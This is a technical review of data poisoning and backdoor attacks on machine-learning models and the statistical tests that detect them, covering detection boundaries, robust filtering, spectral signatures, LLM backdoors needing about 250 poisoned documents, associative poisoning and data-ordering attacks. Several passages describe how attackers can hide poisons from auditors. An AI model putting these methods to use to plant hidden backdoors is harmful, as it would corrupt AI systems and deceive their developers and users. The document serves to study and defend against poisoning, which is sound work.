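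The formula for β up to 3/4 follows from the quadratic law for the KL divergence. For a bell curve shifted by μ, χ²(R‖P) is e^(μ²) − 1, or about n^(2r). The evidence in the whole dataset, n·KL, is therefore about ½n^(1 − 2β + 2r). It grows without limit when r exceeds β − 1/2 and shrinks to zero when r is smaller.

For larger β, this calculation overstates the evidence. Most of the chi-squared divergence comes from values near 2μ, where poisons are rare but clean values are much rarer. Donoho and Jin found it surprising that the best place to look is 2μ rather than μ, where the poisons cluster. But if r is above 1/4, 2μ lies beyond √(2 log n), where the dataset probably contains no values, so the auditor has to look near √(2 log n) instead. The expected number of poisons that far out is about n^(1 − β − (1 − √r)²), and setting the exponent to zero gives the formula for β above 3/4.

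For a million observations the boundary works out as follows:

| Poisons | β | Shift at the boundary (standard deviations) | Shift in the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.00042 |
| 63 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.00015 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.00008 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.00001 |

An attacker who wants to move an average should therefore use many weak poisons. If he uses 4 poisons instead of 251, he can make each one roughly twice as strong, but the total damage falls by a factor of about 30.

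The boundary is sharp only for very large n, and a million is not large enough. If four poisons are each shifted by 3.6, on average only about 0.2 of them will exceed the usual clean maximum of 5.3, so an auditor would normally miss them. Real attackers therefore have somewhat more room to avoid detection than the table implies.

### Higher criticism

The likelihood-ratio test reaches the boundary, but only if the auditor knows both β and r. Donoho and Jin showed that a test called higher criticism reaches it even if the auditor knows neither.

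The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and proudly reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at many levels and keep the largest excess:

HC = max over t of √n · (share of p-values below t − t)/√(t(1 − t))

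The p-value of an observation is the probability that a clean value would be at least as large. An auditor raises the alarm when the higher criticism statistic (HC) exceeds a threshold of roughly √(2 log log n), which grows very slowly with n. The test searches over t, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which part of the tail is informative. A test based only on the largest value also reaches the detection boundary when β is at least 3/4, but when β is smaller, it needs stronger poisons than HC does.

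Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that mixing weak and strong poisons doesn't move the boundary in the attacker's favour. If the shifts vary between poisons but scale with √(log n), the boundary depends only on the largest shift. They also extended the theory well beyond bell curves, and showed that higher criticism still reaches the boundary for a wide class of poisons when the clean values follow a bell curve.

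Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, found that higher criticism misses some detectable attacks when the clean data has heavy tails, with extreme values that follow a power law. A scan test, which counts the observations between two limits instead of above one, does reach the boundary between detectable and undetectable attacks. In such data a single distant value is unremarkable, but a tight group of them is suspicious.

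Higher criticism also requires a known clean distribution and one number per example. Kotekal extends the boundary to data with many dimensions, but warns that reducing each example to one number may throw away the evidence. A version that uses likelihood ratios avoids this problem but requires the auditor to know the distribution of the poison.

### Backdoors on the budget curve are visible from the right direction

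Together, the two theories show that the backdoors in Seddik and Seddik's model depend on the auditor not knowing the trigger direction. In a million examples, the largest clean value in that direction rarely exceeds 5.3 standard deviations. To reach a 90% success rate against the feature learner, the attacker needs a trigger of 6.0 when π is 1% and 18.8 when π is 0.01%. An auditor who knew the direction could pick out many of the poisons in the first case and practically all of them in the second. More data doesn't help the attacker, because the required strength grows as a power of 1/π while the clean maximum grows only as √(log n).

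So the attacker relies on the auditor not knowing the direction. Without it, the auditor might check each example's squared distance from the centre of the clean data. For images of 784 pixels, the size of those in MNIST, the natural variation in that quantity has a standard deviation of about 40 once the data are rescaled to equal spread in every direction. Here is how much the trigger adds:

| π | Added squared distance, linear learner | Added squared distance, feature learner |
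|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 63,000 | 355 |

When π is 1%, feature learning determines whether this crude check catches the trigger at once or can't detect it in any single image. When π is 0.01%, the check catches the trigger with or without feature learning. In this model, an attacker who uses too few poisons makes each one easy to detect.

### Over-poisoning and under-poisoning

Using too few poisons carries another danger, which Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) call under-poisoning in *Pick your Poison*. A weakly planted backdoor may work on the trained model but disappear when the defender repairs it. Over-poisoning makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

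The auditor had the trained model and a small set of trusted images, but didn't look at the training data. Detectability was the probability that the auditor's score ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 meant the auditor did no better than guessing. The attacker put a small patch on images and gave them the target label.

| Dataset | Poisons | Attack success | Detectability |
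|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1.23 million images) | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Lukas and Kerschbaum retrained a model on trusted images to repair it, pushing its internal representations away from the old ones while keeping its parameters close to their old values. To detect a backdoor, they searched for a pattern that fooled the original model but not the repaired one.

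A repair counted as successful if attack success fell to 5% or less and accuracy dropped by no more than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, 500 trusted images, or 1% of the training set, were enough to repair models attacked in six different ways. ImageNet required 2.5%, or about 31,000 images. With only 1%, three of the six attacks on ImageNet still succeeded between 20% and 48% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, raising the number of poisons from 10 to 2,000 increased the accuracy lost in repair from one point to nearly two. But detectability barely rose once the attack was working almost perfectly, and was 0.76 with 50 poisons. An attacker who faced only this detector could therefore use more poisons than the attack needs at little extra risk, although an auditor who examined the data would have more poisons to find. The ImageNet scores rest on only three models per setting, repeated three times,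 so the near-perfect detection there is less certain than it looks.

For CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, 1% of trusted data was enough to detect most backdoors reliably but not to remove them within the two-point limit. Full repair sometimes meant losing eight points. Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed a poisoning attack to survive their repair. It kept at least 35% success on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the repair used trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, but it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled the training process as well as the data kept at least 75% success with a detectability of no more than 0.66.

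### 250 documents at every model size

Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisons while holding the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't separate the effects of count and fraction. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount.

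The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest standard run and 0.00016% for the largest.

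The pattern held for other backdoors. In one set of experiments, Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, learned during continued training to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The model needed more of these examples when they were packed densely into each training batch, possibly because success depends on the number of separate updates that include poison.

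They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The same switch to German took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at every dataset size. In formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required count grows as log log n, where n is the dataset size, so it barely rises. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they taught to comply with harmful requests, the formula gives 30 poisoned examples for 80% success among 1,000 examples and 34 among 100,000. The formula for GPT-3.5 gives 32 and 37, well below the measured range, so it is more reliable for how the count grows than for the count itself. The near-constant count may not be universal, since the poisoned fraction mattered more than the count in a 2026 fine-tuning study.

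Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, since a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight tests. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and 50 to 100 examples of correct behaviour substantially weakened the one in GPT-3.5. However, those examples answered German questions in English, so they targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real developer wouldn't know what that was. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

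The π^(−1/4) law that Seddik and Seddik offer as a mechanism for the near-constant count explains only part of it. If the count stays fixed while the data grow 22-fold, the law requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger. That is less than the 4.7 times required for a linear learner, but in the experiments the same trigger worked throughout. Their learner also trains on unlimited data, so the law can depend on the fraction of poisoned data but not on the count.

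A text trigger is better understood as an extreme case of the theory. If a phrase almost never occurs in clean text, its spread there is close to zero, so even one occurrence lies very many standard deviations from the mean. As in the earlier backdoor example, nearly every occurrence then comes from the attacker, so adding clean text hardly dilutes the effect.

### A constant count against the √n limit

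For poisons one standard deviation from normal, an attacker can hide about 0.15√n among n examples from every test. Suppose, for illustration, that training documents average 1,000 tokens:

| Model size | Documents | Poisons the √n rule can hide | Poisons that sufficed | Shift at the detection boundary for 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 million | about 520 | 250 | 2.3 standard deviations |
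| 13 billion | 260 million | about 2,400 | 250 | 2.9 standard deviations |

The attacker's margin grows from about twofold to nearly tenfold, because the number of poisoned documents he can hide grows with the dataset while the number he needs does not. Each poisoned document can also look somewhat stranger before higher criticism would detect it. Tests that compare averages, variances or other moments of the whole dataset do even worse, because most have no power when β is above 1/2, as Cai and Wu note. Here β is 0.66 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger.

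The √n rule doesn't apply to a trigger that never appears in clean data, because the chi-squared divergence is then infinite. One example containing such a trigger is enough for detection, as Cai and Wu note, so the number of poisons that can stay hidden drops from the order of √n to a few. If 250 of 260 million documents contained the trigger, a random sample of about 3 million would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

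To use this test, the auditor must recognise the impossible example. Web text is full of strings that appear nowhere else, such as misspellings, serial numbers and new product names, so a new phrase is not proof of poisoning by itself. The poisoned documents in these experiments also contained hundreds of random tokens, which a filter for unpredictable text would probably flag. A backdoor with a more natural-looking response would lack that clue. However, Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poisons first, so the auditor can adapt the inspection to the data and the trained model.

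## When damage must leave a detectable trace

The backdoors in Seddik and Seddik's model stay hidden only if the auditor doesn't know the trigger direction, but some tests can find that direction from the data. These tests require a good estimate of how much clean data normally vary, but not the clean mean or the attacker's distribution. They work because a small group of points can't move the average far without also increasing the spread of the data.

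### The mean–variance signature

Pick any direction in the data and let Δ be the distance along it from the clean mean to the mean of the attacker's points. In the contamination model, the overall mean moves by δ = εΔ, and the overall variance becomes

(1 − ε)Var_P + εVar_R + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The last term appears because the two groups have different centres. Since Δ = δ/ε, it equals

(1 − ε)δ²/ε

If the attacker's points are as spread out as the clean ones, this term is the entire rise in variance. With 5% poison and a clean variance of 1, shifting the mean by 0.5 adds 4.75 to the variance, while shifting it by 0.05 adds about 0.05. Reducing the damage tenfold reduces the added variance a hundredfold, as in the quadratic law for the KL divergence. Doing the same damage with fewer points makes the attack easier to detect. With 1% poison, a shift of 0.5 adds 24.75 to the variance.

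An attacker can offset part of the rise by packing his points close together. These are the figures for 5% poison:

| Distance of the poison from the clean mean | Shift in the mean | Variance, poison as spread out as clean data | Variance, poison all at one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.75 | 5.70 |

At a distance of 1, the packed poison leaves the variance slightly below normal, so a check for excess variance finds nothing. The identity still limits the damage. If the auditor measures a variance V and knows that the clean variance is 1, the mean can't have moved by more than

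√(ε(V/(1 − ε) − 1))

With 5% poison, that is 0.051 when V is 1, 0.115 when V is 1.2 and 0.24 when V is 2.

This ceiling assumes that the attacker can only add points. If he can replace them instead, he can delete the 5% of clean values furthest from the mean, which leaves values with a variance of 0.76. He can then put poisoned values in their place, at a distance of 2.4 from the original mean. This returns the overall variance to exactly 1 but moves the mean by 0.12.

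### The filter algorithm

When data has many dimensions, the auditor has to search for the direction in which the attack shows. Images of 784 pixels, rescaled to equal spread in every direction, typically lie about 28 standard deviations from their mean. An attacker can place 5% of the data at that same distance, all in one direction. None of these points is unusually far out, yet together they move the mean by 1.4 standard deviations. Taking the median of each pixel separately doesn't help. If the attacker's direction weights every pixel equally, the medians together are off by about 1.85 standard deviations, which is worse than the mean. But the attack is visible in the variance along that direction, which rises from 1 to about 38.

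Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe an algorithm that exploits this, called filtering:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the greatest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, remove the most extreme points and return to step 1.

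The removal step needs care because clean data have extreme points too. For data that follow a bell curve, the algorithm looks for a distance beyond which there are several times as many points as expected, and removes everything further out. Fewer than a third of the points it removes are clean. When the auditor knows only a cap on the variance, the algorithm removes extreme points at random, with a probability proportional to their squared distance along the direction. On average, this removes at least as many poisons as clean points.

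The algorithm isn't designed to find every poisoned point. Points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean data, but their effects on the mean largely cancel, so keeping them does little harm. The trimming defences that made regression worse discarded a fixed share of the data whether or not anything looked wrong, and the stopping rule avoids this problem too.

The remaining error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, even if the attacker can replace points. For bell-curve data with known spread, the error is of order ε√ln(1/ε), or about 0.09 standard deviations at 5% poison, before a constant factor. If the auditor knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, or about 0.22σ at 5% poison. An error of order ε is unavoidable even if the attacker can only add points, because the attacker can make two different bell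 curves indistinguishable, as in the earlier example.

The guarantee also requires enough samples, on the order of d/ε² for bell-curve data in d dimensions with a fraction ε poisoned. At 5% poison and 784 dimensions, that is about 300,000, again ignoring a constant factor. The auditor must also know the clean variance accurately. If he can't tell a variance of 1.1 from 1, he can't rule out a shift of about 0.09 in the mean.

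### Resilience

The argument doesn't really depend on variance. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, call a distribution (σ, ε)-resilient if deleting any fraction ε of it moves its mean by at most σ. A standard bell curve is (0.109, 0.05)-resilient, because the most damaging deletion, the top or bottom 5%, moves the mean by 0.109.

Two resilient distributions that are close in total variation must have close means. If P and Q are within ε of each other, they share an overlap that holds at least 1 − ε of the probability of each. Deleting at most a fraction ε of either distribution leaves only this overlap. By resilience, that deletion moves the mean by at most σ, so the means of P and Q are each within σ of the overlap's mean and at most 2σ apart. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) sets out this midpoint argument.

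For the bell curve at 5%, the bound is 0.217. This is reasonably tight, since two bell curves 0.05 apart in total variation have means 0.125 apart. To move the mean further than 0.217, an attacker who controls 5% of the data has to produce data that are no longer resilient. A small group of points will then contribute an abnormal share of the mean, and an auditor can look for that group.

Steinhardt and colleagues use this argument to estimate the true mean from manipulated data. The learner searches the data for any resilient subset of the right size and reports its mean. If less than half the data is poison, that subset must overlap heavily with the clean data, so its mean is close to the true one. The search takes exponential time, so practical methods use variance instead. If the attacker controls half the data, he can submit a shifted copy of the clean half, and the learner can only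 guess which half is real.

Heavy tails weaken the protection. Suppose the top 5% of earners receive a third of all income. Deleting them lowers average income by 30%, so the mean depends heavily on a small group even in clean data. An attacker can therefore move the average a long way before the manipulated data look less resilient than real data.

Zhu and colleagues extend resilience from means to other tasks, such as regression. They require that a model fitted to the full distribution still does well after any small deletion, and that any model that does well after a deletion also does well on the full distribution. The total variation distance between a continuous distribution and a finite sample from it is always 1, so the midpoint argument doesn't apply directly to data. They instead use a distance that compares how often values exceed each threshold in each direction. For clean data,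 this distance shrinks as √(d/n).

### Spectral signatures in trained models

A backdoor can work without changing any pixel's average value by much. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that a check on raw images missed the poison because ordinary images vary too much, but the same check worked on the features inside a trained network. The trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so training amplifies it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning that still uses this method, explains that the features of poisoned examples become more like one another than like those of clean examples in the same class.

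The procedure is close to a single round of filtering. The auditor trains a model and, for all the examples with a given label, finds the direction in which the model's features vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The auditor then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the auditor expects.

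Tran and colleagues prove that this separates poison from clean data if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² caps the variance in any direction. With 5% poison, the means must be about 11σ apart, which shifts the overall mean by 0.55σ. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks about as blatant as those in the last row of the earlier table, although the constant 6 is larger than it needs to be.

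They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. Among the runs with 250 poisons on their main network, the outcome depended on how well the backdoor worked:

| Attack success before removal | Runs | Poisons left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 12 | 0 or 1 |
| below 90% | 6 | 1 to 57 |

Poisoned examples separated more cleanly from clean ones when the backdoor was stronger. In the run that left 57 poisons, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a clean model. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. Merging cats and dogs into one varied class of "pets" didn't hide the poison.

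Tran and colleagues described the signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks, but a year later *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an exception. It tested poisoned images that lie close to clean images of the target class in the network's features. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, and in most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. The poisoned images were evidently closer to the average than ordinary images were, like the packed points in the first row of the earlier table.

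How well spectral signature detection works also depends on its settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) attacked models that process computer code, using three kinds of trigger and three poison fractions. They varied the number of directions used, the model that supplied the features and the share of data to remove. In six of the nine scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones, lowering attack success by an average of 42 percentage points. In one of these, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after removal with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time with better ones.

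No settings were best in every case, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't use attack success to choose them. Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the attack still worked. This fits the earlier finding that a backdoor can need only a small, nearly constant number of examples, so removing most of the poison may still leave enough for the attack to work.

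### Curvature around the trigger

An auditor can also examine how the finished model responds to small changes in its input. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies kernel regression, which predicts by taking a weighted sum of an input's similarity to each training example, and uses it as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds m mislabelled examples, all nearly identical. Scaled so that an example's similarity to itself is 1, and with the attacker's label also set to 1, their effect on the prediction for a triggered input is

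Δf = k₀m/(nλ + m)

Here k₀ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, n is the number of training examples and λ is the regularisation strength. The effect grows in proportion to m at first, then levels off at k₀.

The poison also makes the loss curve more sharply as the input changes. This extra curvature is concentrated in one direction and has size R·(Δf)², where R depends on the kernel and on where the triggered input lies relative to the poison. Damage therefore again grows linearly with the number of poisons, while the trace grows quadratically, until the effect levels off.

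Nonlinear kernels let the attacker keep the poison's effect while shrinking the spike. For a bell-shaped kernel of width ℓ, R is r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance from the triggered input to the poison. With ℓ = 1, reducing r from 1 to 0.1 raises the effect by 64% but makes the spike 37 times smaller. As r approaches zero, the spike vanishes but the effect remains. This is because the poison in effect creates a rounded peak in the model's predictions, which is flat at the top, whereas a linear kernel has no such flat region.

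Granziol's claim that attacks in this regime are provably undetectable by spectral methods is too strong, because the formula covers only the curvature that comes from the slope of the prediction. Another part of the curvature is the prediction error multiplied by how much the prediction itself bends, and a prediction can bend even where its slope is zero, as at the top of a hill. That part vanishes if the auditor measures error against the attacker's label, which the model fits well, but not if the auditor uses the correct label. The trigger's effect on the prediction must also rise from none to full somewhere between the clean input and the triggered one, so an auditor who knew the trigger could follow the path between them and find the slope.

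Granziol looked for the same behaviour in 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an L-shaped trigger, and tested whether the direction of greatest curvature, viewed as an image, matched the trigger. As the poison fraction rose, the attack began to work before the match appeared, so at some fractions an attacker can succeed without being detected by this test. At higher fractions, the trigger became visible.

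In some runs the match later faded although the attack still worked, because the trigger had moved to another direction. In one such case on CIFAR-10, with 0.8% poison, the trigger appeared most clearly in the third direction, so an auditor should check several directions. A different attack, which warps the whole image too slightly for people to notice, produced a clear grid pattern with only 0.1% poison.

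The lag is hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. Granziol measured the match against the known trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. In the main experiments, the attacker also chose new images to poison on every pass through the data, so at a nominal poisoning rate of 1%, about 60% of the images outside the target class would carry the trigger at least once in 90 passes. When the poisoned images stayed the same, the attack was a little weaker and the trigger appeared in a less consistent order across settings.

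### What the gradient penalty costs

Granziol's proposed defence penalises the model during training when its loss is steep in the input. The theory shows that the penalty weakens poison, but also that it always reduces the model's ability to fit its training data. These are the results with 2% poison, using randomly cropped and flipped training images:

| Strength of penalty | Accuracy / attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy / attack success, 450 passes |
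|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly eliminates the attack, but accuracy is 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovers 3.9 of those points but also raises attack success to 71%, almost the same result as 90 passes with the middle penalty. For weaker penalties, longer training does improve the trade-off, adding about 1.4 points of accuracy at 82% attack success.

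The paper's results contradict its conclusion that the combined defence produces the first known networks immune to data poisoning. The only setting in the table that comes close to immunity is the least accurate, and it loses its protection with more training. Granziol's proof covers only this penalty, so it does not show that every defence must reduce accuracy. Tran and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they removed the poisoned images and retrained.

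### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in the auditor's favor in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They claim that a test can detect any effective poisoning of a dataset, however much computing power the attacker has.

The test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data. For a given input, each model assigns every possible label a p-value, the share of reference examples at least as unusual as the input would be with that label. The labels whose p-values exceed a threshold r form the model's prediction set. The test raises an alarm if the two sets have no label in common.

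If neither dataset is poisoned, each set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − r. Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − r)², or 9.75% at r = 0.05. Their calculation treats the two datasets, each with the test input attached, as independent, but they can't be independent when they share that input. Adding the two error rates gives a valid limit that is only slightly higher, at 10%.

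The guarantee of detection depends on the definition of an effective attack. The clean model's prediction set must exclude the attacker's label at threshold r, and the poisoned model's must contain only that label. The two sets then share no labels, so any attack that meets the definition triggers the alarm. But an attacker only needs to change the model's answer. If the poisoned model ranks the attacker's label first but keeps the correct one in its prediction set, the attack works and the sets overlap, so the test misses it.

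The experiments put a small patch on images from CIFAR-10 and from GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. These are the results at r = 0.05:

| Dataset | Poison fraction per pass | Attack success | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 10.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
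| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Detection is very good once the backdoor is firmly established, and false alarms are rare. When the backdoor is only partly established, the attack succeeds more often than the test detects it, as in Granziol's experiments. At a poisoning rate of 0.01% on GTSRB, the attack succeeded on 88% of triggered signs and the test caught 72%, so at least 15% of triggered signs fooled the model without raising an alarm. The test also flagged nearly 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 images even without poisoning, so some of its alarms come from the odd look of the patch.

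These attacks used more poisoned images than the fractions suggest, because the attackers chose new images on every pass. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% is 5 images per pass, or about 1,000 different images over 200 passes.

The auditor in these experiments had a complete clean copy of the training set, and the suspect dataset was the same set with poison added. An auditor with both copies could find the altered images by comparing them, or just train on the clean one. A realistic auditor would have a small trusted sample and a large amount of new data. Esfandiari and colleagues say they don't know how much clean data their test needs.

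They also tried a subtler attack, which slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered image. It succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of attacked images while flagging 3% of clean ones. This result is encouraging, but the attack falls outside the proof's natural scope, because the formal definition concerns triggers placed on existing labelled examples. The theorem also doesn't cover regression or attacks that add new examples, so it doesn't apply to the SpamBayes attack, which used no trigger and worked entirely by adding messages.

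## Changes that a given test cannot register

Most tests reduce a dataset to a few numbers, such as the average of each feature, and compare them with the values for clean data. Such a test cannot detect a manipulation that leaves those numbers unchanged, no matter how much the data changes in other ways or how many samples the auditor collects.

### Single features and pairs of features

Suppose half the applicants in a set of loan records are women, and the lender approved half of the women and half of the men. An attacker turns some of the women's approvals into rejections and the same number of men's rejections into approvals:

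| | Clean | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 25% | 20% |
| Women rejected | 25% | 30% |
| Men approved | 25% | 30% |
| Men rejected | 25% | 20% |

Suppose an attacker alters a lender's records so that they show approvals for 60% of men and 40% of women. Half the applicants are still women, and half of all applications are still approved, so an auditor who checks each feature separately finds nothing. But a model trained on these records will learn to approve men and women at those different rates.

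The change is large. By altering 10% of the records, the attacker raised the correlation between being a man and getting a loan from 0 to 0.2. The mutual information between sex and loan approval rose from 0 to 0.020 nats, which is also the KL divergence from the clean data, because the two features are independent there. The combined share of rejected women and approved men rose from 50% to 60%, and an auditor who counts them needs about 270 records to detect the change with false alarm and miss rates of 5% each.

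Checking every pair of features is practical. Forty features make 780 pairs, and the stricter threshold needed to avoid false alarms raises the number of records required only to about 800. The covariance filters described earlier also respond to pairs. But an attacker can manipulate larger groups, for example by making an even number of "yes" answers among three yes-or-no features more common than an odd number, while every pair of the three stays independent. Checking every larger group is much harder, because a hundred features make 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five.

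### Associative poisoning

In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) attacked image generators by replacing training photographs so that two chosen features appeared together more often, while each feature kept its overall frequency. The photographs came from CelebA (celebrity faces) and Recipe1M (food), and the generators were Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP. For each setting they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models, then used classifiers to label the features in the generated images.

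| Features | Generator | Correlation, clean to poisoned | Mutual information, clean to poisoned | Image quality after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.13 to 0.48 | 0.008 to 0.119 | worse |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 to 0.44 | 0.009 to 0.093 | worse |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.000 to 0.022 | no significant change |
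| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.012 | no significant change |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 to −0.12 | 0.010 to 0.007 | no significant change |
| Vanilla, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.000 to 0.031 | better |

The attack changed the correlation in the intended direction every time, though only slightly for olive oil and eggs. Mohus and colleagues describe image quality, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, as nearly identical, but by their own tests the difference is statistically significant for three of the four Diffusion-GAN pairs (last column). An auditor without clean models for comparison would probably not notice the difference.

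The manipulation leaves the frequency of each feature in the training data unchanged by construction. The evidence that the frequencies also stay the same in the generated images is weaker. None of the 12 comparisons of feature frequencies showed a significant difference, but the frequencies varied widely between models. High cheekbones appeared in 6% to 51% of the generated faces, compared with 45% of the training photographs. With this much variation, a comparison of ten models on each side could easily miss a real shift.

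This attack also needs far more of the data than a backdoor does. In a worked example, Mohus and colleagues replace 58% of the training images, although they say that their supply of replacements limits the attack to 20% of the dataset. For the lipstick pair, the effect was significant when the attacker's share of the data was 10%, but not when it was 5%. Similar attacks on the average colours of images gave mixed results, and one attempt to strengthen a correlation weakened it.

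Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic to check all pairs of features because the work grows exponentially with the number of features, but by their own formula it grows only with the square. It is harder to know which associations are genuine. They suggest flagging pairs with unusually high mutual information, but acknowledge that genuine associations can be stronger than planted ones. This check would also do little against an attacker who erases an association, since low mutual information is normal. The attacker can also choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

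### The order of training examples

A reordered dataset contains the same examples as the original, so the total variation distance and KL divergence between the two are zero. No test that ignores order can detect the change. But most neural networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each small batch of examples, so the order of the batches affects the result.

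Suppose a learner estimates an average by starting at 0 and moving 1% of the way towards each new value. Given 500 zeros and 500 ones in random order, it ends near 0.5, typically within about 0.04. If all the zeros come first, it ends at 0.993. A learner that adds up the values and divides by 1,000 gets 0.5 either way, so the effect of reordering depends on the training method as well as the data.

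Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, set out the general principle. After N batches with step size η, the model's parameters are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼgₖ

where θ₁ is the starting point, gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on batch j at that point, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with those that came before it, and this is the part the attacker controls.

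On CIFAR-10, changing only the order of the batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples into different batches reduced it to roughly chance. A classifier of news articles was much less vulnerable, and reordering its batches did essentially no harm. Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using genuine examples. These succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when not, compared with 99% for altered images. Some of their attacks repeat or omit examples, so an auditor who counted the examples the learner received would detect those attacks.

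Later work suggests that the effect depends on how much of the order the attacker controls. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of all possible inputs. With either of two fixed orders, repeated on every pass through the data, test accuracy reached 99.5% within 700 passes. With a fresh shuffle on every pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes, and an adversarial order prevented learning. According to LeDoux, the order-dependent terms point in a consistent direction when the order repeats, so their total grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas under fresh shuffles they largely cancel and their total grows only as the square root of the number of steps.

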